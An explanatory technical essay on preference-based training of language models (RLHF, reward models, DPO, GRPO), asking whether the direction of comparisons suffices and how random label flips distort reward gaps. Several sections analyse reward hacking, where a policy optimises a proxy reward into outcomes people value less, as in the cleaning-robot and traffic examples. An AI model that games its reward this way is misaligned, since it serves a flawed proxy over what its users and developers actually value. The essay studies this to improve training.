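# Is the direction of a preference enough? Learning values from noisy comparisons

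## How comparisons are turned into a trained model

Large language models first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that stage, a model can continue a passage but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further, partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games, and ChatGPT later made it famous. By 2026, RLHF was one stage of training among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes recipes that also include training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. AI models now supply some of the judgments that only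 people used to supply.

Lambert gives an example of the comparisons used in training. A user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly says that the user will be fine and should go through the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other, warmer reply acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run, and tells the user to pick one or two points for the audience to remember and then rest. An annotator, a person who judges such pairs, picks the warmer reply.

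The record of that judgment contains the prompt, the two replies and a mark on the winner. This is a comparison, a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but not how much better. The mark would be the same whether the annotator found the warm reply slightly nicer or thought the blunt one would do real harm. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

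### Utility and the probability of a choice

The theory behind the method assumes that each answer has a utility, a number for how good the answer is to a person, or to people on average. Nobody observes utilities directly, but suppose the warm reply has utility 2, the blunt reply 1, and a third reply, which advises the user to call in sick, −2. Ordinal information gives only the order of the replies, with warm first, blunt second and calling in sick third. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them, such as that the drop from blunt to calling in sick is three times the drop from warm to blunt. If the third reply had utility 0.9 instead, the ordinal information would be the same.

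A single comparison shows which option an annotator prefers, but not by how much. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as a defect of the standard labels (left, right or equal) and proposes replacing them with a scale that also records how much better the preferred option is.

Annotators disagree with one another, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. A link function is the increasing curve that turns a utility difference into the probability of being preferred. Two answers of equal utility each win half the time, and the better answer's share climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and uses the logistic curve:

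P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = utility of A − utility of B

A utility difference of 0.5 gives the better reply a 62% probability of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so once the gap is large, widening it barely changes how often the better reply wins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. As with Elo points, only differences matter, so adding 10 to the utility of every reply doesn't change any of the probabilities.

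*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer comes out higher. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a different link function. A utility difference of 1 then means winning 84% of the time instead of 73%. The utilities inferred from the same win rates therefore depend on which link function the developer picks in advance, and real people may not follow it.

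### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons to give each answer a score that stands in for utility. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number.

Take the presentation example again, and suppose that the untrained reward model gives the warm reply 0.2 and the blunt reply 0.5. The winner's score minus the loser's is −0.3. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap becomes a 43% predicted chance that the annotator would pick the warm reply. The annotator did pick it, so the prediction was poor, and the training loss measures how poor:

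loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

Here the loss is 0.85. A training step then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, which raises the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's. The strength of this push equals the probability the reward model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. This probability is 57% at the start, 27% once the warm reply leads by 1, and 2% once it leads by 4.

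The push never reaches zero, so training on a single comparison for long enough would drive the two scores apart without limit. In practice, early stopping and comparisons with the opposite result prevent this. If warm replies beat blunt ones of the same kind in 73 of every 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the score gap is very close to 1. A reward model can therefore learn the size of a gap that no annotator stated, because the assumed link function converts how often each kind of answer wins into a difference in scores.

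Those frequencies are rarely available for any particular pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, so that each chatbot had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each answer with one other answer, once. A reward model therefore cannot work out each answer's score separately. It has to learn features that recur across prompts, such as warmth, length or correctness, and score new answers by them. This is why the datasets are large. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard one, used 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million pairs.

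### Training the policy on the scores

The policy is the model that developers want to improve, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats. No person looks at these new answers, and the reward model's scores are used in place of annotators' judgments.

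Unchecked, this process would move the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the scores may mean very little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The quantity they maximise is:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the answers that the policy now generates and averages the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability). It is zero when the policy has not changed. The symbol β stands for optimisation pressure, meaning how far training may move the policy from its starting point in pursuit of reward: a larger β makes the penalty weaker. (Much of the literature, Lambert's textbook included, uses β for the weight of the penalty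 itself, so that a larger β there means less movement.)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing to the same high-scoring answer every time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty helps preserve abilities the policy acquired in earlier training.

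This objective has an exact solution, which is worth having in view because much of the later argument turns on it:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose the warm and blunt replies are the only two available, the starting policy gives each 50%, and the reward model scores the warm one higher by 1. The best policy then gives the warm reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 4. Because the formula uses only the product of reward and β, a reward model that scores the warm reply higher by 4 has the same effect at β = 1 as the first reward model has at β = 4. The two reward models therefore produce different policies at the same β, even though they agree about which reply is better.

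Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. That paper's experiments used 64 answers per prompt. According to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the scores may come from either a reward model or a program that checks the answers. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so better-than-average answers get positive values and worse-than-average answers get negative ones. The update raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its value.

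### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works in reverse. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy. For two answers to the same prompt:

reward gap = (1/β) × [log(new ÷ starting probability of A) − log(new ÷ starting probability of B)]

The full expression for a single answer's reward contains a further term that takes a great deal of computation, because it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards for A and B, and the term cancels because it is the same for both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds on this result. It puts the expression into the loss described above and adjusts the policy itself until it predicts the annotators' choices well.

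At the first step the policy equals the starting policy, so the implied gap between the warm and blunt replies is zero and the implied chance that the warm one wins is 50%. The update makes the warm reply more probable relative to the blunt one. As in reward modelling, the updates get smaller once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. DPO is much simpler to run than the two-stage method because it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. In principle both methods have the same optimum, although Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has kept beating simpler alternatives despite being harder to run.

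### Why comparisons became the usual feedback

A developer could instead ask annotators to score each answer from 1 to 5 and train on the scores. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their annotators compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. On the simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

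They also tested whether training on comparisons led to worse performance than training on exact scores. A program with access to the true reward supplied either comparisons between clips or the total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Because the program's answers contained no errors, the experiment tested how easily a network learns from each kind of signal, not whether people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

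Some annotation forms do record the strength of a preference. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators rated each pair on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss, dropping the strength, before training the reward model.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's purpose is to identify good answers, so any scoring that keeps the answers in the right order will do. The common benchmarks for reward models fit this view, because they mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, as Razin and colleagues note. The argument is sound if the only task is to pick the top-scoring answer from a list. But a policy trained under a penalty also responds to the sizes of the gaps between scores, as the two reward models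 above showed, and Christiano and colleagues remark that relative magnitudes matter on the robot tasks. Is it enough for the training data to record which of two answers is better, or must it also record how much better? And when some of the recorded directions are wrong, do the errors cancel out, or does training produce a model that pursues something other than what people value?

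## What has to have the right sign

When people say that preference training gets the sign right, they may mean a single recorded label, the majority of labels on a pair of answers, the reward model's ordering of all the answers, the difference in average utility between two policies, or the direction of one training step. Any of these can be right while the next is wrong. The argument that comparisons are enough starts from the label and ends with a trained policy, so it has to justify each inference from one of these to the next.

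### Five meanings of a correct sign

A recorded label has the right sign if it marks the answer with the higher utility for the annotator who judged the pair. Suppose 100 annotators all find the warm reply to the panicking presenter better than the blunt one, but 27 mark the blunt one because they misread a reply or click the wrong button. Those 27 labels have the wrong sign, though the majority still favors the warm reply.

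The majority of labels on a pair has the right sign if it favours the answer with the higher average utility across people. The majority can have the wrong sign even when every label correctly records what that person wants. Suppose three people value a change to an answer at +1, +1 and −10. Two of them vote for the change and one votes against it, but its average value is about −2.7. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that the majority and the average have the same sign if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average.

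A reward model has the right ordering if, for every two answers A and B, it scores A above B exactly when A has the higher average utility. Correct majorities don't guarantee this, because annotators never see most pairs. In the presentation example, the warm reply had utility 2, the blunt one 1 and the advice to call in sick −2. If annotators compare the warm reply with each of the others, the majority prefers it both times. A reward model that scores the warm reply 2, the blunt one −2 and the advice to call in sick 1 is consistent with both majorities, yet it ranks calling in sick above the blunt reply.

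A policy's average utility is the utility of each answer weighted by how often the policy gives it, averaged over prompts. The reward model has the right sign for a pair of policies if the one with the higher average reward also has the higher average utility. Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply 5, the blunt one 1 and the advice to call in sick −2. These scores rank the replies correctly, and only the warm reply's score is off. One policy always gives the blunt reply. Another gives the warm reply half the time and tells the user to call in sick the other half. Their average utilities are 1 and 0, but their average rewards are 1 and 1.5, so training on this reward would favour the worse policy.

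*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward and a utility hackable if they disagree in this way on at least one pair of policies. In its example, a robot earns 1 for each room it cleans, while its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The robot earns 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner values those results at 2.5 and 3. If the owner valued the kitchen at 2, no choice of rooms would produce such a reversal. With the kitchen at 3, ranking the rooms in the owner's order is not enough to prevent one, because rewards of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 still favour the attic and bedroom.

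A training step has the right direction if it raises the policy's average utility. In group-based methods such as GRPO, each answer's push depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect of one small step. Taken by itself, an answer's term changes the logarithm of that answer's probability by roughly

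step size × advantage × a squared quantity that is never negative

so the sign of the advantage alone decides whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

As Ono and colleagues point out, a large error on one answer shifts the group average and can flip the signs of the others. This happens with the scores 5, 1 and −2. The average utility of the three replies is 1/3, so the blunt reply, at 1, is better than average and should become more likely. But the average score is 4/3, so training makes it less likely, even though its own score is correct and all three replies are in the right order. The step still helps overall here, because it mostly moves probability from calling in sick to the warm reply.

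A whole step can also go the wrong way when the objective is correct. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one adjustable number. Training uses random samples to estimate the gradient, the slope that shows which way to move the number. The estimate is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time, which averages +1/4, so the number should go down. An optimiser that keeps only the sign of each estimate and takes equal-sized steps moves the number up three times out of four. This is the same problem as in the +1, +1, −10 example, but with samples instead of people.

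### The argument that direction is enough

The case for relying on comparisons alone has five premises:

1. Each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. Enough comparisons therefore give the right ordering of answers.
3. A reward with the right ordering has the right optimum.
4. Training steps that follow that reward go the right way.
5. Errors stay as rare during training as they were in the data.

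If all five hold, training leads to the policy that people value most, and nobody has to record how much better one answer is than another.

The first premise has to be true of each pair of answers, not just of the dataset as a whole. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the utility gap widens. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, assume that an answer wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its true reward is higher. This assumption would fail for an annotator they describe, who favours answers from GPT-4 over answers from the older GPT-3 regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of the pairs, this annotator labels those pairs correctly and the other 20% wrongly, and collecting more labels from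 the same annotator does not correct this systematic error. Nishimori and colleagues' proofs for noisy labels require error rates below one half in each direction, so they do not cover an annotator this biased. The proofs also do not help with the three people who value a change at +1, +1 and −10, because those labels contain no errors to correct.

Correct majorities lead to a correct ordering only if mistakes are independent enough to average out and the data covers the answers that matter. According to Sun and colleagues, ranking N answers from random pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N × log N, but preference datasets often contain only N/2. The reward model has to infer the rest, and a kind of answer that is missing from the data could end up anywhere in the ordering. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that closely matches the labels will also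 mostly match the true order. But their overall guarantee requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs, which is far stricter than requiring them to be right more often than wrong.

The second premise also assumes that there is a single ordering to find. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

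If the policy can give any answer to any prompt and training doesn't penalize it for changing, a reward with the right ordering gives the right optimum, because the best policy always gives the top-ranked answer. Under the usual penalty, the optimum also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the right ordering still gives an optimal policy with a higher average utility than the starting policy, as long as the starting policy gives every answer some probability and the answers are not all equally good. But that policy can still have a lower average utility than one trained on the true utilities. For example, a starting policy that gives the three presentation replies equally often has an average utility of 0.33. With β = 1, training on the true utilities would raise this to 1.68. Training on scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which have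 the same order, would raise it only to 0.47, and the policy would still tell the user to call in sick 30% of the time.

A developer could respond by weakening the penalty, which means raising the optimisation pressure β. The policy would then come closer to always giving the top answer, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. But it would also move further from the starting policy, so the result would depend more on the assumption that errors stay rare.

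The third premise can also fail when one network has to answer many prompts. An adjustment that improves its answers to some prompts may worsen its answers to others, and the best compromise depends on how much each change is worth.

Training on a reward with the right optimum may still make the policy worse for a while, and training usually stops before reaching the optimum. So the fourth premise needs the reward and the utility to agree about the policies along the way. Skalse and colleagues use a strict test, under which no change that raises the reward may lower the utility. They prove that if policies can mix answers in any proportion, the only rewards that meet this condition are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the utility does. Training needs less than this, because a single run follows one path and may never make a change that raises the reward but lowers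 the utility. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition conservative. The premise also assumes that the optimiser preserves the relative sizes of the pushes it receives, which the optimiser that kept only the signs did not do.

The final premise concerns the new answers that the policy generates during training, which no annotator has judged. The premise would fail if the reward model's mistakes were rare at first but carried high scores, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the reward model gives all of the starting policy's answers the same score, except for one in a thousand that it overrates by 7 points. With β = 1, the best policy under the formula from the previous section gives those overrated answers 52% of the time. An accuracy test on the starting policy's answers would hardly detect the problem.

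*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for proxy rewards, which it requires only to be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the base policy hardly ever reaches, and optimisation may lead the new policy to those situations.

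### Whether a reward model needs more than order

Sun and colleagues argue that any scores will work if they put the answers in the right order. Changing the scores but not their order would alter the predicted probability that one answer beats another but, in their view, not the result of the optimisation. They apply this to sampling-based optimisation, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and to contextual bandits, in which a system picks one option for each situation it meets. This is useful in practice because predicting the winner is easier than predicting the exact odds, so a developer can use an ordinary classifier as a reward model. They also prove that, if the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold and the data is plentiful, the standard method recovers the true reward up to an added constant, so comparisons can still carry information about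 size.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, take the opposite view. In their example, two models differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal data can always select the best available model, and they conclude that annotators should state how much an improvement is worth. They judge models by a single developer's preferences, so their objection doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

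They also doubt that the Bradley-Terry model can recover how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The win rates are almost the same, so the model fits almost the same score gap to both pairs, although the second improvement matters much more.

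The two positions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues consider a system that can pick the best answer to each prompt separately. Given Whitfill and Slocum's two models, such a system would take model A's answer to the medical question and model B's answers to the rest. Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who has to choose one model, from a set limited by what the network can represent and how far it may move from its starting point. Training a policy is closer to the second situation whenever improving its answers to some prompts worsens its answers to others. More accurate labels would not remove this tradeoff, because Whitfill and Slocum's proof holds even if every comparison is correct.

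## Mistakes made at random

People who agree about which answer is better still sometimes mark the wrong one. The flip rate, η, is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the correct one. The simplest assumption is that every comparison has the same flip rate and that flips are independent of each other. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that when yes-or-no labels have this kind of noise, a learner choosing among a finite set of rules can still find an accurate one at any flip rate below one half, given enough examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct the training loss for such errors.

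### Why the sign survives

Write +1 for a label that favours answer A and −1 for a label that favours answer B, and let s be the average label that error-free annotators would give. A flip turns +1 into −1 and −1 into +1, so:

average recorded label = (1 − η) × s + η × (−s) = (1 − 2η) × s

At η = 0.3 the average shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its sign. At η = 0.5 it is zero, and above 0.5 its sign reverses, so extra data makes a learner more confident of the wrong answer.

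A smaller signal takes more data to detect. Chance moves the average of n labels by about 1/√n, so when a flip rate of η multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η, detecting it takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That factor is 6.25 at η = 0.3 and 100 at η = 0.45. If 60% of error-free judgments would favour A, about 100 error-free labels are enough to put the average two standard errors above zero. With a flip rate of 0.3, only 54% of the recorded labels favour A, and reaching the same threshold takes about 620 labels. With a flip rate of 0.45, the share is 51% and it takes about 10,000.

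Majority votes show the same effect on a small scale. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 judges, it is right 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. These figures assume that the judges err independently. If all five misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way, their majority vote is no more accurate than one judge's answer.

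### How often annotators disagree

Nobody can read η off a dataset, because the dataset doesn't record which labels are correct. Repeated judgments give an indirect estimate. If two judgments of a pair have the same correct answer and the same flip rate, they match when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is therefore (1 − η)² + η², which rearranges to:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2η)²

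The right-hand side determines how many labels the developer needs. At 70% agreement, for example, the developer needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many.

The cleanest test for random mistakes is to have people repeat the same comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. By the formula above, that corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, which requires 2.8 times as many labels. The true flip rate is probably lower, because switching to "about the same" also counted as disagreement. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", though this difference is uncertain because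 the groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons.

People also disagree with one another. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.47 for five annotators who judged 120 pairs of answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure leaves out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. If annotators couldn't call a tie, they would presumably decide many of these cases almost at random.

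Treating all disagreement between people as error makes the flip rate look higher than it is, because some of them simply want different things.

Collecting several judgments of each pair lowers the flip rate. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of more than 5,000 pairs of long research reports and kept the majority's choice. If each expert is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, so the flip rate falls from 20% to about 10%.

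### Right order, wrong sizes

Random flips preserve the order of two answers but change how far apart they seem. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the formulas for DPO. If A would win a share p of error-free comparisons and each label is flipped with probability η, A wins a share q = (1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p) of the recorded comparisons, and DPO fits a reward gap of log(q / (1 − q)).

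If the true Bradley-Terry gap is 4, the better answer should win 98.2% of comparisons. With a flip rate of 10%, it wins only 88.6% of the recorded ones, and DPO estimates the gap as about 2.05. For a true gap of 1, the same flip rate lowers the win rate from 73.1% to 68.5%, and DPO's estimate is about 0.78. The first gap is four times the second, but its estimate is only 2.6 times as large. The recorded win rate can't exceed 90% for any true gap, so DPO's estimate can't exceed about 2.2.

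Increasing the optimisation pressure β doesn't fix this. Roughly doubling β would give the gap of 2.05 the same effect on the policy as the original gap of 4, but the gap of 0.78 would then have the effect of a gap of about 1.5 instead of the original 1. Flips therefore matter even when they don't change the ordering, because a policy trained under a penalty depends on the sizes of the gaps.

A developer who knows the flip rate η can undo the distortion by computing p = (q − η) / (1 − 2η). For large gaps, though, a small error in η changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 11%, the gap of 1 comes out as 1.03 and the gap of 4 as 5.2.

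### Correcting the loss

The method of Natarajan and colleagues builds the same correction into training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to DPO in 2024 under the name rDPO. It replaces the usual loss on each comparison with:

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the recorded label − η × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2η)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. Suppose A is the correct winner. The record shows A as the winner with probability 1 − η and B with probability η. Averaged over both possibilities, the loss for "A wins" has a weight of [(1 − η)² − η²] / (1 − 2η), which equals 1, and the loss for "B wins" has a weight of [η(1 − η) − η(1 − η)] / (1 − 2η), which equals 0.

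This holds only on average. At η = 0.3 the recorded label has a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label a weight of −0.75, so the correction magnifies chance variation along with the signal and saves no data. It can also misbehave on single pairs. For DPO's logistic loss, the formula simplifies to:

corrected loss = usual loss − η / (1 − 2η) × implied reward gap

This loss falls without limit as the gap in favour of the recorded winner widens. As with the usual loss, conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

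A simpler remedy, cDPO, trains on a blend of the recorded and reversed labels, weighted 1 − η and η. This lowers the model's confidence in each label, but it also shrinks the fitted gaps a second time. In the example above, the fitted value for the true gap of 4 would be 1.44.

### Which errors averaging removes

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flips that are equally likely on every pair from flips that become more likely as the two answers get closer in utility. It models the second kind with the Bradley-Terry curve, multiplying the utility gap by a number α that represents how reliably annotators notice differences. Averaging recovers the order under both kinds of noise, because the better answer still wins more than half the time on every pair. Ordering two nearly equal answers takes many labels, but misordering them does little harm.

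The two kinds of noise affect gap sizes differently. With α = 0.5, DPO estimates gaps of 4 and 1 as 2 and 0.5. Their ratio is unchanged, so doubling β corrects both, whereas no single change to β can do this with uniform flips.

Flips can also depend on a feature of the answers, such as length or a confident tone. If fewer than half the labels on each pair are wrong, the majority will still be correct given enough labels per pair. But a reward model generalises from features across many pairs, so it can learn a preference about length from a cluster of flips on long answers. If most labels on some kind of pair are wrong, averaging over more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

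Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured errors of direction and scale separately. They simulated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons of answers with 10 or 50 features, where the true weight of each feature was known. The angle between the learned and true weights measures error in direction, which determines how the model ranks answers. Relative error also includes errors in the weights' overall size, even when their proportions are right. The results below are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

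| Labels | Method | Angle error | Relative error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All correct | DPO | 9° | 0.16 |
| Uniform flips | DPO | 22° | 0.63 |
| Uniform flips | rDPO | 22° | 0.41 |
| Flips tied to a feature | DPO | 34° | 0.67 |
| Flips tied to a feature | rDPO | 34° | 0.56 |

Under uniform flips, the corrected loss restored much of the scale but did not improve the direction. The remaining angle error is consistent with the claim that such flips preserve direction on average, because they also weaken the signal, so a dataset of fixed size estimates the direction less precisely. Flips tied to a feature behaved like uniform flips when the features followed a symmetric bell curve, but pulled the estimate towards that feature when the distribution was skewed. At a flip rate of 40%, DPO's angle error reached 58°, and none of the methods tested recovered the true direction.

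### Experiments on language models

Luo and colleagues then trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 19,852 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight when the model being trained strongly contradicts the label. They also tested the method from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which uses similar evidence to treat each label as partly correct, partly reversed and partly a tie.

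| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

At a flip rate of 30%, the 19,852 comparisons carry roughly as much information as 3,200 error-free ones, which is consistent with the decline under ordinary DPO. The corrected loss recovered part of the difference. Blending the labels made the results worse, as the shrinking gaps would suggest.

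It is less clear why the other two methods performed so well. Both beat ordinary DPO even with no added flips, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. But the methods may also help in ways largely unrelated to finding flips. At the 30% flip rate, 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, against 30% of PLC-DPO's, the share expected from spreading the correction at random. Yet their win rates were nearly the same. Cho and colleagues report that, in a test with 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO's score for suspected flips ranked a corrupted pair above an uncorrupted one 73% of the time. So the method can partly distinguish them, even if its corrections in the other experiment weren't concentrated on the flips.

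In Cho and colleagues' own test, with flip rates from 5% to 30%, PLC-DPO won 62% to 71% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. The best result came at a flip rate of 20%, but the test had only 80 prompts, so a difference of several points could easily be due to chance.

Flips on close calls may be harder to correct. Luo and colleagues prove that someone who knew the true utilities, and thought a flip as likely as not, would still misjudge whether a label was flipped 27% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, compared with 2% when they differ by 4. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on data about harmless answers. Their method, PORT, reduces the influence of individual words or word fragments where the rejected answer looks suspiciously likely compared with the chosen one. With 40% uniform flips, a separate model rated 53% of answers safe after training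 with PORT and 38% after DPO. With flips concentrated on close calls, it rated 49% and 38% safe. The two conditions were not very different, though, because the chance of a flip in the second never exceeds 50% for any pair, and an average of 40% leaves little room for that chance to vary between pairs.

The largest of these experiments also made flips more likely on close calls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so they knew the correct winner of every pair. They built 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed the correct winner in 33.6% of the comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128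 new prompts.

With or without flips, the best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without flips and 95.1% with them. The fit shows that the gain kept growing in much the same way with flips, though they may still have reduced it. Growth this slow also limits the harm from losing data. If the gain were proportional to the square root of the logarithm, losing nine-tenths of the 300,000 comparisons would reduce it by only about a tenth.

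## What comparisons reveal about order and about size

If mistakes are random, enough labels on a single pair reveal which answer is better. Ranking a thousand answers is harder because they form 499,500 pairs, and no developer can pay for many judgments of each. The ranking has to come from a small and unreliable sample.

### Ranking from unreliable comparisons

Computer scientists call this problem noisy sorting. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study a version in which nobody may ask about the same pair twice. The items have a true order, and each judgment is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where γ is a fixed margin. The aim is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments.

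That ranking will usually contain some mistakes. Only the judgment that directly compares two neighbours in the true order shows which belongs first, and at a flip rate of 30%, that judgment is wrong 30% of the time. Large mistakes are much rarer. A wrong ranking can fit the data as well as the true one only if at least half of the judgments on which the two rankings disagree are wrong. If they disagree about d pairs, the probability that this happens is at most e^(−2dγ²). At a flip rate of 30%, γ is 0.2, and the bound is 45% for 10 pairs but 0.03% for 100.

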